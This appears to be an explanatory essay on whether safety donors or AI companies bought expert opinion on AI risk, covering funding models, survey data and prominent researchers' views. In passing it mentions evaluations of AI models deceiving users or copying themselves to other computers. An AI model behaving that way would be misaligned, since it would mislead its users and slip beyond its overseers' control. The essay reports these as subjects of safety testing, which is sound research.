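Sorting donations by purpose is better for finding out which side of the regulation debate has more money, while sorting them by source is better for measuring how much AI companies spend on politics. Purpose matters for the first question because Leading the Future gains nothing from a gift to its opponents. People make mistakes when they switch between the two methods. For example, a critic who counts the $40 million as proof that "doomers" are rich can't also count it as corporate money when arguing that the industry is buying favourable rules, unless the critic accepts that some "doomers" are part of the industry.

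Even sorting the money by source does not clearly separate the two sides, because other AI companies own much of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% in June, and estimates of Amazon's ranged from the mid to high teens. Google therefore indirectly bore about $5.6 million of the cost of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. If Google and Meta split the cost of their $10 million California committee evenly, Google put $5 million into it, slightly less than its indirect contribution to Public First Action.

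## How much money does it take to manufacture a scientific consensus?

There is no fixed price, because the effect of a donor's money depends on what share of a field's research it funds and how much the researchers it supports differ from the rest. In a field of 20 research groups, $10 million a year could noticeably change the balance of published results, while the same change would cost $1 billion a year in a field a hundred times larger.

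Money can move expert opinion in at least four ways:

- A funder can pay researchers to change topic, for example with grants for a subject that few people study.
- It can fund researchers who already lean its way. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection, and it shifts a field's conclusions without changing anyone's mind.
- It can publicise the results that suit it and leave out the rest.
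- It can create posts and venues, such as fellowships, professorships and conferences, which affect who gets heard.

None of these methods requires a researcher to lie. A researcher can truthfully say that no funder influenced their views and still be prominent because a funder liked those views.

### Industrial selection

The term comes from *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), which took the idea from the history of heart drugs. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. Researchers disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether irregular heartbeats became less frequent, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective.

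Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more strictly, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views didn't change after he began working with the industry, but its support helped him publish a great deal and become influential. Researchers without industry money began using his measure too. Then a large randomised trial, published in 1989, showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

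Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check whether funding could mislead a field even if it never influenced any individual's judgement. Its 20 researchers try to work out whether patients do better with a drug or without it:

1. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but the researchers don't know this.
2. In each round, a researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They then revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and they count their colleagues' results as well as their own.
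3. Researchers use different methods, and some methods make the drug look better or worse than it is.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer who takes their place copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a person who runs many trials.
5. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is.

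Paying for 20 extra trials a round, about a quarter more than the average researcher ran, made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. Paying for 100 made it even less likely. If everyone's methods were equally accurate, the company's money had no effect, because the company had nobody to favour.

Wide variation in methods often led all the researchers to settle on the worse option, even without company money. A field can therefore be badly wrong without a funder having caused the error.

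In the model, independent public funding given on merit can also make the bias worse. Suppose a government agency supports every researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Someone who runs 60 doesn't qualify, but if the company pays for 20 more, they reach 80 and get a government grant as well. Holman and Bruner found that the agency did much better if it ignored company-funded trials when it chose whom to support. A safety donor's grant could likewise lead to others, since a longer list of publications helps a professor win grants.

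The model omits an important safeguard: its simulated researchers never question whether a colleague's method is sound. Real researchers often do, and several industry-funded scientists helped lead the trial that exposed the heart drugs. But nobody can run an equivalent trial on AI systems that don't exist yet, so a mistaken consensus about them, in either direction, could last longer.

### What a shift in the evidence would cost

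Suppose 20 research groups study whether a technology is dangerous, and each publishes one study a year. Ten groups use a method that reports danger in 70% of studies, and the other ten use one that reports it in 30%. A donor then pays the first ten groups to do three times as much research.

| | Studies a year | Studies reporting danger | Share reporting danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the donor | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 50% |
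| With the donor | 30 + 10 = 40 | 21 + 3 = 24 | 60% |

A majority of studies now report danger, even though nobody has changed their mind or their method. At $500,000 a study, the 20 extra studies cost $10 million a year. That price is realistic for medicine, where the standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is about $500,000 a year (Brookings, 2023). AI research may be cheaper. At $192,400 a study, the average annual size of a National Science Foundation grant, the extra studies would cost $3.8 million a year.

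If the field had 2,000 groups instead of 20, the donor would have to spend $1 billion a year on 2,000 extra studies. The $10 million that moved the small field by ten percentage points would move the large one by about a fifth of a point.

A simple formula covers both cases:

*share of studies reporting danger = 50% + (donor's share of research spending × 20 points)*

The 20 points are the gap between the method the donor favours (70%) and the field's average without the donor (50%).

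| Donor's share of all research spending | Studies reporting danger | Cost if others spend $10 million a year | Cost if others spend $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50.6% | $0.3 million | $31 million |
| 10% | 52% | $1.1 million | $111 million |
| 25% | 55% | $3.3 million | $333 million |
| 50% | 60% | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 80% | 66% | $40 million | $4 billion |

The donor has to match everyone else's combined spending on the field to move the results by ten points. Even with unlimited money, the donor could not push the share above 70% this way. A 60% majority of studies is also far from a consensus, and a careful reviewer who sorted the studies by method would immediately see where the majority came from.

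The first row roughly describes safety donors' position in university machine learning. In alignment research outside companies, they probably provide more than half of the funding. They could therefore have a large effect on alignment research but almost none on the wider field.

The 20-point gap matters as much as the donor's share. If the groups a donor picks are no more likely than others to report danger, the gap is zero and the donor does not change the balance of results, however much it spends. Governments pay for most of the research in many sciences, and few people take this as proof that the conclusions are false. Critics who point to the safety donors' large share of alignment research would therefore also have to show that the donors favour researchers who reach more alarming conclusions than those they turn down.

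The effect could continue after the donor stops paying. In the example, the first ten groups now produce three-quarters of the studies. If they also train three-quarters of the students, the field will eventually have 15 groups like them and five of the other kind. The share of studies reporting danger would then stay at 60%.

In most sciences, manufacturing a consensus would take decades because professors keep their jobs for a long time. It could happen much faster in machine learning, because the field is growing so quickly that newcomers soon outnumber existing researchers. Its main conferences grew tenfold in a decade. A donor who wanted a lasting effect might therefore do better to fund training than research.

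A conference can also give one side an advantage for little money. Drug companies organised a meeting on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the heart drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. The programme had three talks on measuring whether the drugs worked. One speaker argued that counting deaths would cost too much, another criticised Lown's system for classifying patients, and Morganroth explained how to analyse heartbeat data. Researchers who disagreed attended but weren't on the programme. The meeting must have cost far less than a trial lasting several years. But money alone can't make a venue respected, and Morganroth was a serious scientist whose views were influential before the companies took an interest in him.

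### The price of redirecting researchers

Getting researchers to change what they work on is expensive, at least in medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated the cost from the behaviour of NIH applicants. The agency usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also runs competitions on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2–3 million for each.

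Myers first measured how close each funding competition was to each scientist's earlier papers, using software that compares the topics in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. He then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depends on that closeness and on the money available. He corrected for the fact that more money attracts more rivals, which discourages some scientists from applying and would otherwise make money seem to matter less than it does. From these estimates, he calculated how much more money a scientist must expect before they will accept a subject further from their own.

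Changing what scientists work on takes a lot of money. A 10% increase in expected funding shifts a scientist's work by only about 1%, according to Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*. An early version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

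One standard deviation is a modest change. An appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and testing a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in monkeys would be roughly one standard deviation less similar. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, puts the price of a 30% change, which is common among applicants, at about $4 million per scientist.

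His accounts differ on how long the change lasts. In 2019 he wrote that winners' new direction fades after four to five years, but in his 2024 lecture he described the redirections as persistent. The answer would matter a great deal to a donor who wanted to convert a field.

In the example of the 20 groups, a donor could also reach 60% by persuading five of the second ten groups to adopt the first method. At $4 million per group, this would cost $20 million. If the change lasted four years, that would be half the cost of funding extra studies over the same period.

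But Myers measured how much it costs to get scientists to change topics, not conclusions. Nobody appears to have measured how much it costs to make them adopt a method because of the answer it tends to give, and many would presumably refuse at any price. A scientist paid by the NIH to study a treatment for opioid addiction can still report that it fails, and a professor who accepts a grant to study AI risk may conclude that people have exaggerated the danger. That professor would then have less reason to apply for the next grant, though, so the field could still end up with mostly worried researchers.

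The estimate may also be too high for AI. Medical laboratories often have single pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, which can make it hard for a scientist to change subjects. A machine learning researcher who moves from image recognition to alignment can usually keep the same computers and most of the same skills.

A donor doesn't need to persuade the average scientist. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that a call's closeness to a scientist's earlier work affects whether they apply far more than money does. Being in the top 1% for closeness has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The people who answer a call for research on AI risk will therefore mostly be those already doing similar work. A grant programme meant to change what researchers do will work partly by selecting people who needed little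 persuasion.

### Publicising only convenient results

A funder can also leave the researchers alone and choose which of their results other people see. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy, called selective sharing. Scientists in the model test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one and share their results with one another. Policymakers run no tests themselves, but start out doubtful about the new treatment and update their beliefs based on the studies they hear about.

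Each policymaker hears directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants the policymakers to reject the new treatment sees every study and passes on only those in which the treatment did badly. The propagandist never invents or alters a result.

In one simulated case, the old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Each of 20 scientists gives the new treatment to ten patients per round. A policymaker who hears from ten of the scientists learns of about 55 successes and 45 failures, a margin of ten that correctly favours the new treatment.

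By chance alone, about 26% of such small studies have fewer than five successes. The propagandist can therefore pass on about five of the 20 studies each round, which together have about 16 more failures than successes. Overall, the policymaker sees six more failures than successes and becomes increasingly certain of a false conclusion, although every study was honest and the scientists have reached the right answer.

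To be safe in this case, the policymaker would have to hear from 16 of the 20 scientists. The number is so high because, in the model, policymakers can count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If they noticed the repeats, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker but could still mislead people.

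Larger studies are a better defence. If each study had 1,000 patients instead of 100, the share pointing the wrong way would fall from about 13% to less than 0.1%, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to pass on.

In a second version, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production, the propagandist pays for research and hides the results that don't help. The best tactic is to divide the money among the smallest possible studies. Someone who can afford 1,000 patients could run 1,000 studies with one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, making the treatment seem never to work. Drug companies' selective reporting is a well-known example, and researchers quoted by Drug Discovery News want companies to be required to publish every trial.

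Biased production costs more than selective sharing, and it is riskier because readers may dismiss a study once they learn who paid for it. Adding independent scientists weakens biased production, because their honest results crowd out the propagandist's. But it may make selective sharing more effective if each policymaker can listen to only a few scientists, since a larger field gives the propagandist more misleading studies to choose from.

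Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to or being paid to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who tries to be fair by covering one study from each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the reporter covered every study.

Both sides in the AI debate could share results selectively. A safety group could circulate tests in which a model deceived its users, and a company could circulate tests in which it behaved well. Neither would need much money, so small publicity budgets don't rule the tactic out. But selective sharing creates a gap between what researchers and the public believe. It can't explain a consensus among researchers unless they too rely on what others choose to send them instead of reading the full literature.

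### Tobacco, climate and the price of doubt

The tobacco industry combined several of these methods. In December 1953 the heads of six American cigarette companies met to plan a response to evidence that smoking causes cancer. They set up a research committee, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers stressing the studies that suited the industry. It also supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected scientist who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. Hueper was right, but his work helped the companies argue that cigarettes were not the only suspected cause of lung cancer.

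The committee and its successor gave researchers roughly $300 million over four decades. The cigarette companies spent about $6.7 billion, more than 20 times as much, on US advertising and promotion in 1998 alone. The research money did not buy agreement among scientists. In 1964, ten years after the committee began work, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

The campaign may still have delayed regulation for a long time, as Weatherall and colleagues believe. They acknowledge that its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the industry's political donations and the popularity of smoking, including among doctors and legislators.

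The most often quoted figure for climate change comes from the sociologist Robert Brulle's 2014 study of 91 organisations that oppose climate action. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* reports that their combined income averaged just above $900 million a year. A common objection is that most of this money was not for climate work. The Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, for example, also work on taxes, health care and many other issues. If a tenth of the income went to climate work, which is only a guess, the sum would be about $90 million a year.

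Climate scientists did not come to doubt that humans are warming the planet. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reviewed the abstracts of about 12,000 research papers and found that 97% of those that took a position on the cause of recent warming attributed it to human activity. The tobacco and climate sums therefore paid for campaigns of doubt, not for a consensus, and neither campaign won over most of the experts.

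Doubt may be much cheaper to produce than consensus. In a field of 1,000 researchers, building a consensus requires winning over hundreds of people, many of whom have other sources of money, while ten credible dissenters may be enough to make the public think that experts disagree. Supporting the dissenters' research at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, and journalists looking for balance would provide much of the publicity for free.

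Disagreement among experts could help either side in the AI debate. Opponents of regulation benefit if lawmakers respond by waiting for more evidence. Safety advocates benefit if lawmakers decide to guard against a danger that many experts take seriously, even if others dismiss it. Safety donors might therefore achieve a lot by keeping a minority view credible, and in a small field a few million dollars a year could be enough to do that. The accusation that they manufactured a consensus is a much stronger claim, because they would have had to change the views of most researchers in a field where others provide nearly all of the money.

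## Does the record suggest that concern about AI risk was bought?

The record suggests that donors did not buy the concern of machine learning researchers in general. In 2016, when safety philanthropy had barely begun, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. The median was the same in 2023. Donors probably had more influence on which risks researchers study, who joined the field and which policies were ready when politicians asked for them.

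### Researchers' answers over time

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked machine learning researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report on the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. They asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

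For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and reached 18,459 working addresses.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving it at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
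| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Share who think alignment is more valuable to work on now than other AI problems | 8% | – | 31% |

Donors gave roughly $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and Coefficient Giving alone gave about $46 million in 2023. Funding grew about fivefold or more, but the median did not change. Support for safety research rose, with nearly all of the increase coming before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Donor-funded work may have contributed, but AI systems also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and the surveys can't separate the two causes.

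The often-quoted finding that 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction combines answers to four questions. The 38% comes from the question about five outcomes. The other three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about future AI advances in general, another about the next 100 years, and the last about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median was 10% for the last version and 5% for the other two. That is odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the numbers are clearly rough guesses.

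Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, made a similar point in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). She thought the 5% result deserved attention but "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". This is a reason to distrust the exact level, but it matters less for the timing, since the question about five outcomes kept the same wording.

The respondents also appear divided. In 2023, 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. More than half said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

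Concern about AI risk is older than the donors' money. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to 100 of the most-cited living AI authors in May 2013, two years before Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety. The 29 who replied put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average. Such a small sample proves little, and Bostrom is among the best-known people warning of the danger, but it is hard to attribute the result to grants that nobody had yet made.

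This test of timing stops in 2023, and donors have given most of their money since then. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but describes the results only as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' views. If researchers' concern has risen sharply since 2023, donors' money could explain part of the rise, but so could the much more capable models of those years.

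In the newest large survey, conducted in June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked researchers who had recently published AI papers what one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use came first with 11%, and hype, at 5%, also ranked above existential risk.

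In the short account *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the same team, answers that the survey "suggests not". That goes too far, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which already exists. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger listed. The two surveys are compatible, and neither suggests that extinction dominates researchers' thinking.

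### Who paid for the surveys

Safety donors paid for the surveys that produced the 5% figure. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 survey. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their support. The 2023 paper's acknowledgments also list Jaan Tallinn and Alexander Berger for help with the research but don't specify what they did.

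Some researchers think this affected the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

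Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the group has little incentive to please funders. This defence is weak, because the money may be easy to find precisely because donors like the results. Her description of the method is more convincing. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 each. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust after starting. The team also registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so critics can check the calculations.

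Grace and colleagues also looked for signs that the people who replied were unusual:

- In 2016 they compared 406 respondents with 399 people who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations and about two and a half fewer years in the field, but came from similar regions.
- In 2023 people working in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Women were 66% as likely, and authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%.
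- Among the most-cited respondents of 2023, those with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of everyone. Among those with 20 years or more in their field, the share was 48%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).
- People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction, the same as the whole sample.

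The last check is the most useful because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote their view of it. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues write in the journal version of the paper that most groups replied at similar rates, but this understates the gaps for industry staff, women and highly cited authors.

None of these checks can show how the other 85% would have answered. Suppose some of them ignored the survey because they thought the danger was nonsense and would have answered 0%, while the rest would have answered like the respondents. If the sceptics made up 10% of non-respondents, which AI Impacts considers unlikely, the share of all researchers giving at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. If they made up a sixth, the median would drop below 5%, so it is not very secure. Even then, almost a third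 of researchers would give the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

Other organisations have surveyed AI experts, though apparently none has asked a large sample for a probability of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise several of these surveys. One, by Bao and colleagues, found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts and found that they shared the public's wish for more regulation. The AAAI's survey of 475 people found that 77% would prioritise an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing human-level AI. These results are consistent with widespread caution among experts but can't confirm the 5%.

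O'Donovan and colleagues are a useful check because they think the field of AI safety has put too much weight on extinction. But their survey has a lower response rate. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited.

Sceptics' surveys can be slanted too. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had the AAAI ask 193 of its fellows when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied (AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*). More than nine in ten said it would take over 25 years or never happen. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts don't see a threat, although the survey had no question about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

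### Who signed the warnings

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so safety donors helped pay for it.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the signatories by employer or funder. Many, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, worked for AI companies. Others were academics with safety grants, such as Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start in 2016. Some had no obvious tie to either side, such as Martin Hellman, a retired Stanford cryptographer. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua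 Bengio and Ilya Sutskever as the three most-cited AI researchers in history. All three signed, Sutskever while he was at OpenAI.

A proper test would compare the grants that academic signatories held before May 2023 with those of similar academics who did not sign. If the signatories were much more likely to have had safety money, that would give some support to the claim that their concern was bought, though the difference could also arise because donors choose people who already agree with them.

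In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Employing 1,100 people at Anthropic's average staff cost would take about $1.3 billion a year, nearly as much as the low estimate of all safety philanthropy in 2026, so donors could not have outbid the signers' employers.

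Some of the 1,100 signers may have entered the field through training that donors paid for. They may also have had little to lose by signing, because a slowdown that binds every company harms each one less than slowing alone would. But their shares gain value when AI advances quickly, so their letter fits poorly with the claim that safety donors pay for concern about AI risk.

The idea that concern was bought fits the wider field even less well. In the 2023 survey, about 1,560 respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Safety donors' university grants in 2024 could support projects by roughly 80 academics worldwide. Most of the worried respondents cannot have been supported by this money, although some will have read papers it funded.

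### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun thinks the warnings are badly mistaken, and their funding explains little of this disagreement.

Hinton worked part-time for Google from 2013 until May 2023, when he resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The University of Toronto and Canadian public bodies supported much of his earlier research. No safety donor appears to have funded him before he changed his mind about those dangers, and his tie to Google gave him a reason to keep quiet. He has said he changed his mind because the newest language models could do so much and because copies of a model can easily share what they learn.

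Bengio's case is less clear. Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million in 2017 for AI safety research in Montreal, including $1.6 million for his group. He made catastrophe a main public theme only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. That year he spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences.

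Most of the money therefore came after the warnings. The 2017 grant came before them and may have led Bengio to think about AI risk earlier than he otherwise would have. But Joelle Pineau, who shared that grant, spent the following years leading AI research at Facebook, now Meta, so the grant didn't lead all its recipients in the same direction.

LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 until late 2025 and kept a professorship at New York University. Meta gains if people believe that AI is safe, so his opinion matched his employer's interest. But he also argued for years that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even though Meta was spending billions on them. His calm about the danger comes partly from that technical view. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a nonprofit research centre, is also sceptical of the danger, and she has no Big Tech salary.

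Hinton and LeCun each worked for a large technology company for about a decade and came to opposite conclusions about AI risk. Anyone who attributes Bengio's views to safety money or LeCun's to Meta's money also has to explain Hinton's.

### What donors probably did change

The charge that concern about AI risk was bought is much stronger if it doesn't claim that donors created the concern. Donors could pay people who were already worried to do research, train successors and draft policies, without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. This is called industrial selection. When ChatGPT made politicians take notice of AI in 2023, people worried about extinction had more institutes and proposals ready than people with other worries.

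The surveys are an example of how safety funding can influence which AI risks get attention. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of extinction, and newspapers reported that they saw a 5% chance of it. O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers name their own worry, and 3% chose extinction. Both results are honest, but safety donors funded the question that made headlines. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017 in any subject. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for AI and its regulation. She has better evidence for this influence on the agenda than for the claim that the ecosystem is artificial.

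Donors also affected who entered the field, for example through the training programme MATS. They don't account for all of the field's growth, because some MATS trainees would have entered anyway and company researchers wrote many of the new safety papers. But donors probably supply most of the money for alignment research outside companies, and they strongly influenced which ideas were seriously tested there.

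The clearest evidence is about policy. A team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, tested whether AI models could do dangerous things such as copying themselves to other computers. In September 2023 the team, now the separate organisation METR, proposed that companies commit in advance to such tests and to stronger safeguards if a model failed them. Anthropic published such a policy the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Some of the companies might have developed similar policies themselves, but a donor-funded group had a detailed proposal ready when they needed one.

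Having a policy ready helps donor-funded groups get a hearing, but officials can still reject it. For example, the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Donors may also have increased concern by making the arguments better known. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them.

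These differences may arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are the ones who read about them. A more dramatic comparison in the 2023 paper can't be right. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but elsewhere in the paper the same group's median for that outcome is 5%.

A donor who pays for a course influences the students who find its arguments convincing, but that isn't a manufactured consensus if the arguments, not the money, persuaded them. The danger is that students hear only one side, though universities provide some protection. Academics interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a sceptical culture, and one said that raising the idea of runaway AI progress risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".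 Staff at the leading companies said managers encouraged such conversations, so the subject was more respectable there than in universities.

Setting an agenda isn't necessarily a distortion. The National Science Foundation does it whenever it opens a programme on a new subject. It becomes a problem if the subject gets far more attention than it deserves, and people who disagree about the size of the danger will also disagree about how much attention it deserves. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public choose the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Safety donors mostly fund work on other dangers. They would reasonably answer that they look for problems few others fund, but this also makes their spending a poor guide to what most researchers worry about.

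### The same test for industry money

AI companies gain when researchers and the public are optimistic about AI, so the same questions apply to their money. Company investment in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and the share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. This timing is poor evidence that companies bought optimism, because the mean answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed. One rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the other fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

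Company employees do not stand out much either. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent in industry gave extinction a 5% chance, the same as the median academic. Industry staff were slightly more hopeful, giving a median 30% chance to an outcome that is good on balance, compared with 25% for academics. People choose their employers partly because of their opinions, so even this small gap may have nothing to do with pay. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which relates opinions about AI risk to whether a speaker works in industry or academia, has the same problem. Apparently nobody has compared academics' opinions before and after they received company grants.

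AI researchers as a whole are much more optimistic about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of them think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of people in Britain. One explanation is that people who expect a technology to do good are more likely to spend their careers on it. This is simpler than supposing that companies bought the optimism, even though about half of the AI faculty whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace had received company money. Anyone who accepts the simpler explanation should also accept that people who fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers.

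Companies have probably done more than donors to set the field's agenda. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies also own most of the computing power needed to train the largest models, so academics studying those models often depend on the companies for access. This affects safety research too, because a university group can test a company's model for deception only as closely as the company allows, whoever pays for the project.
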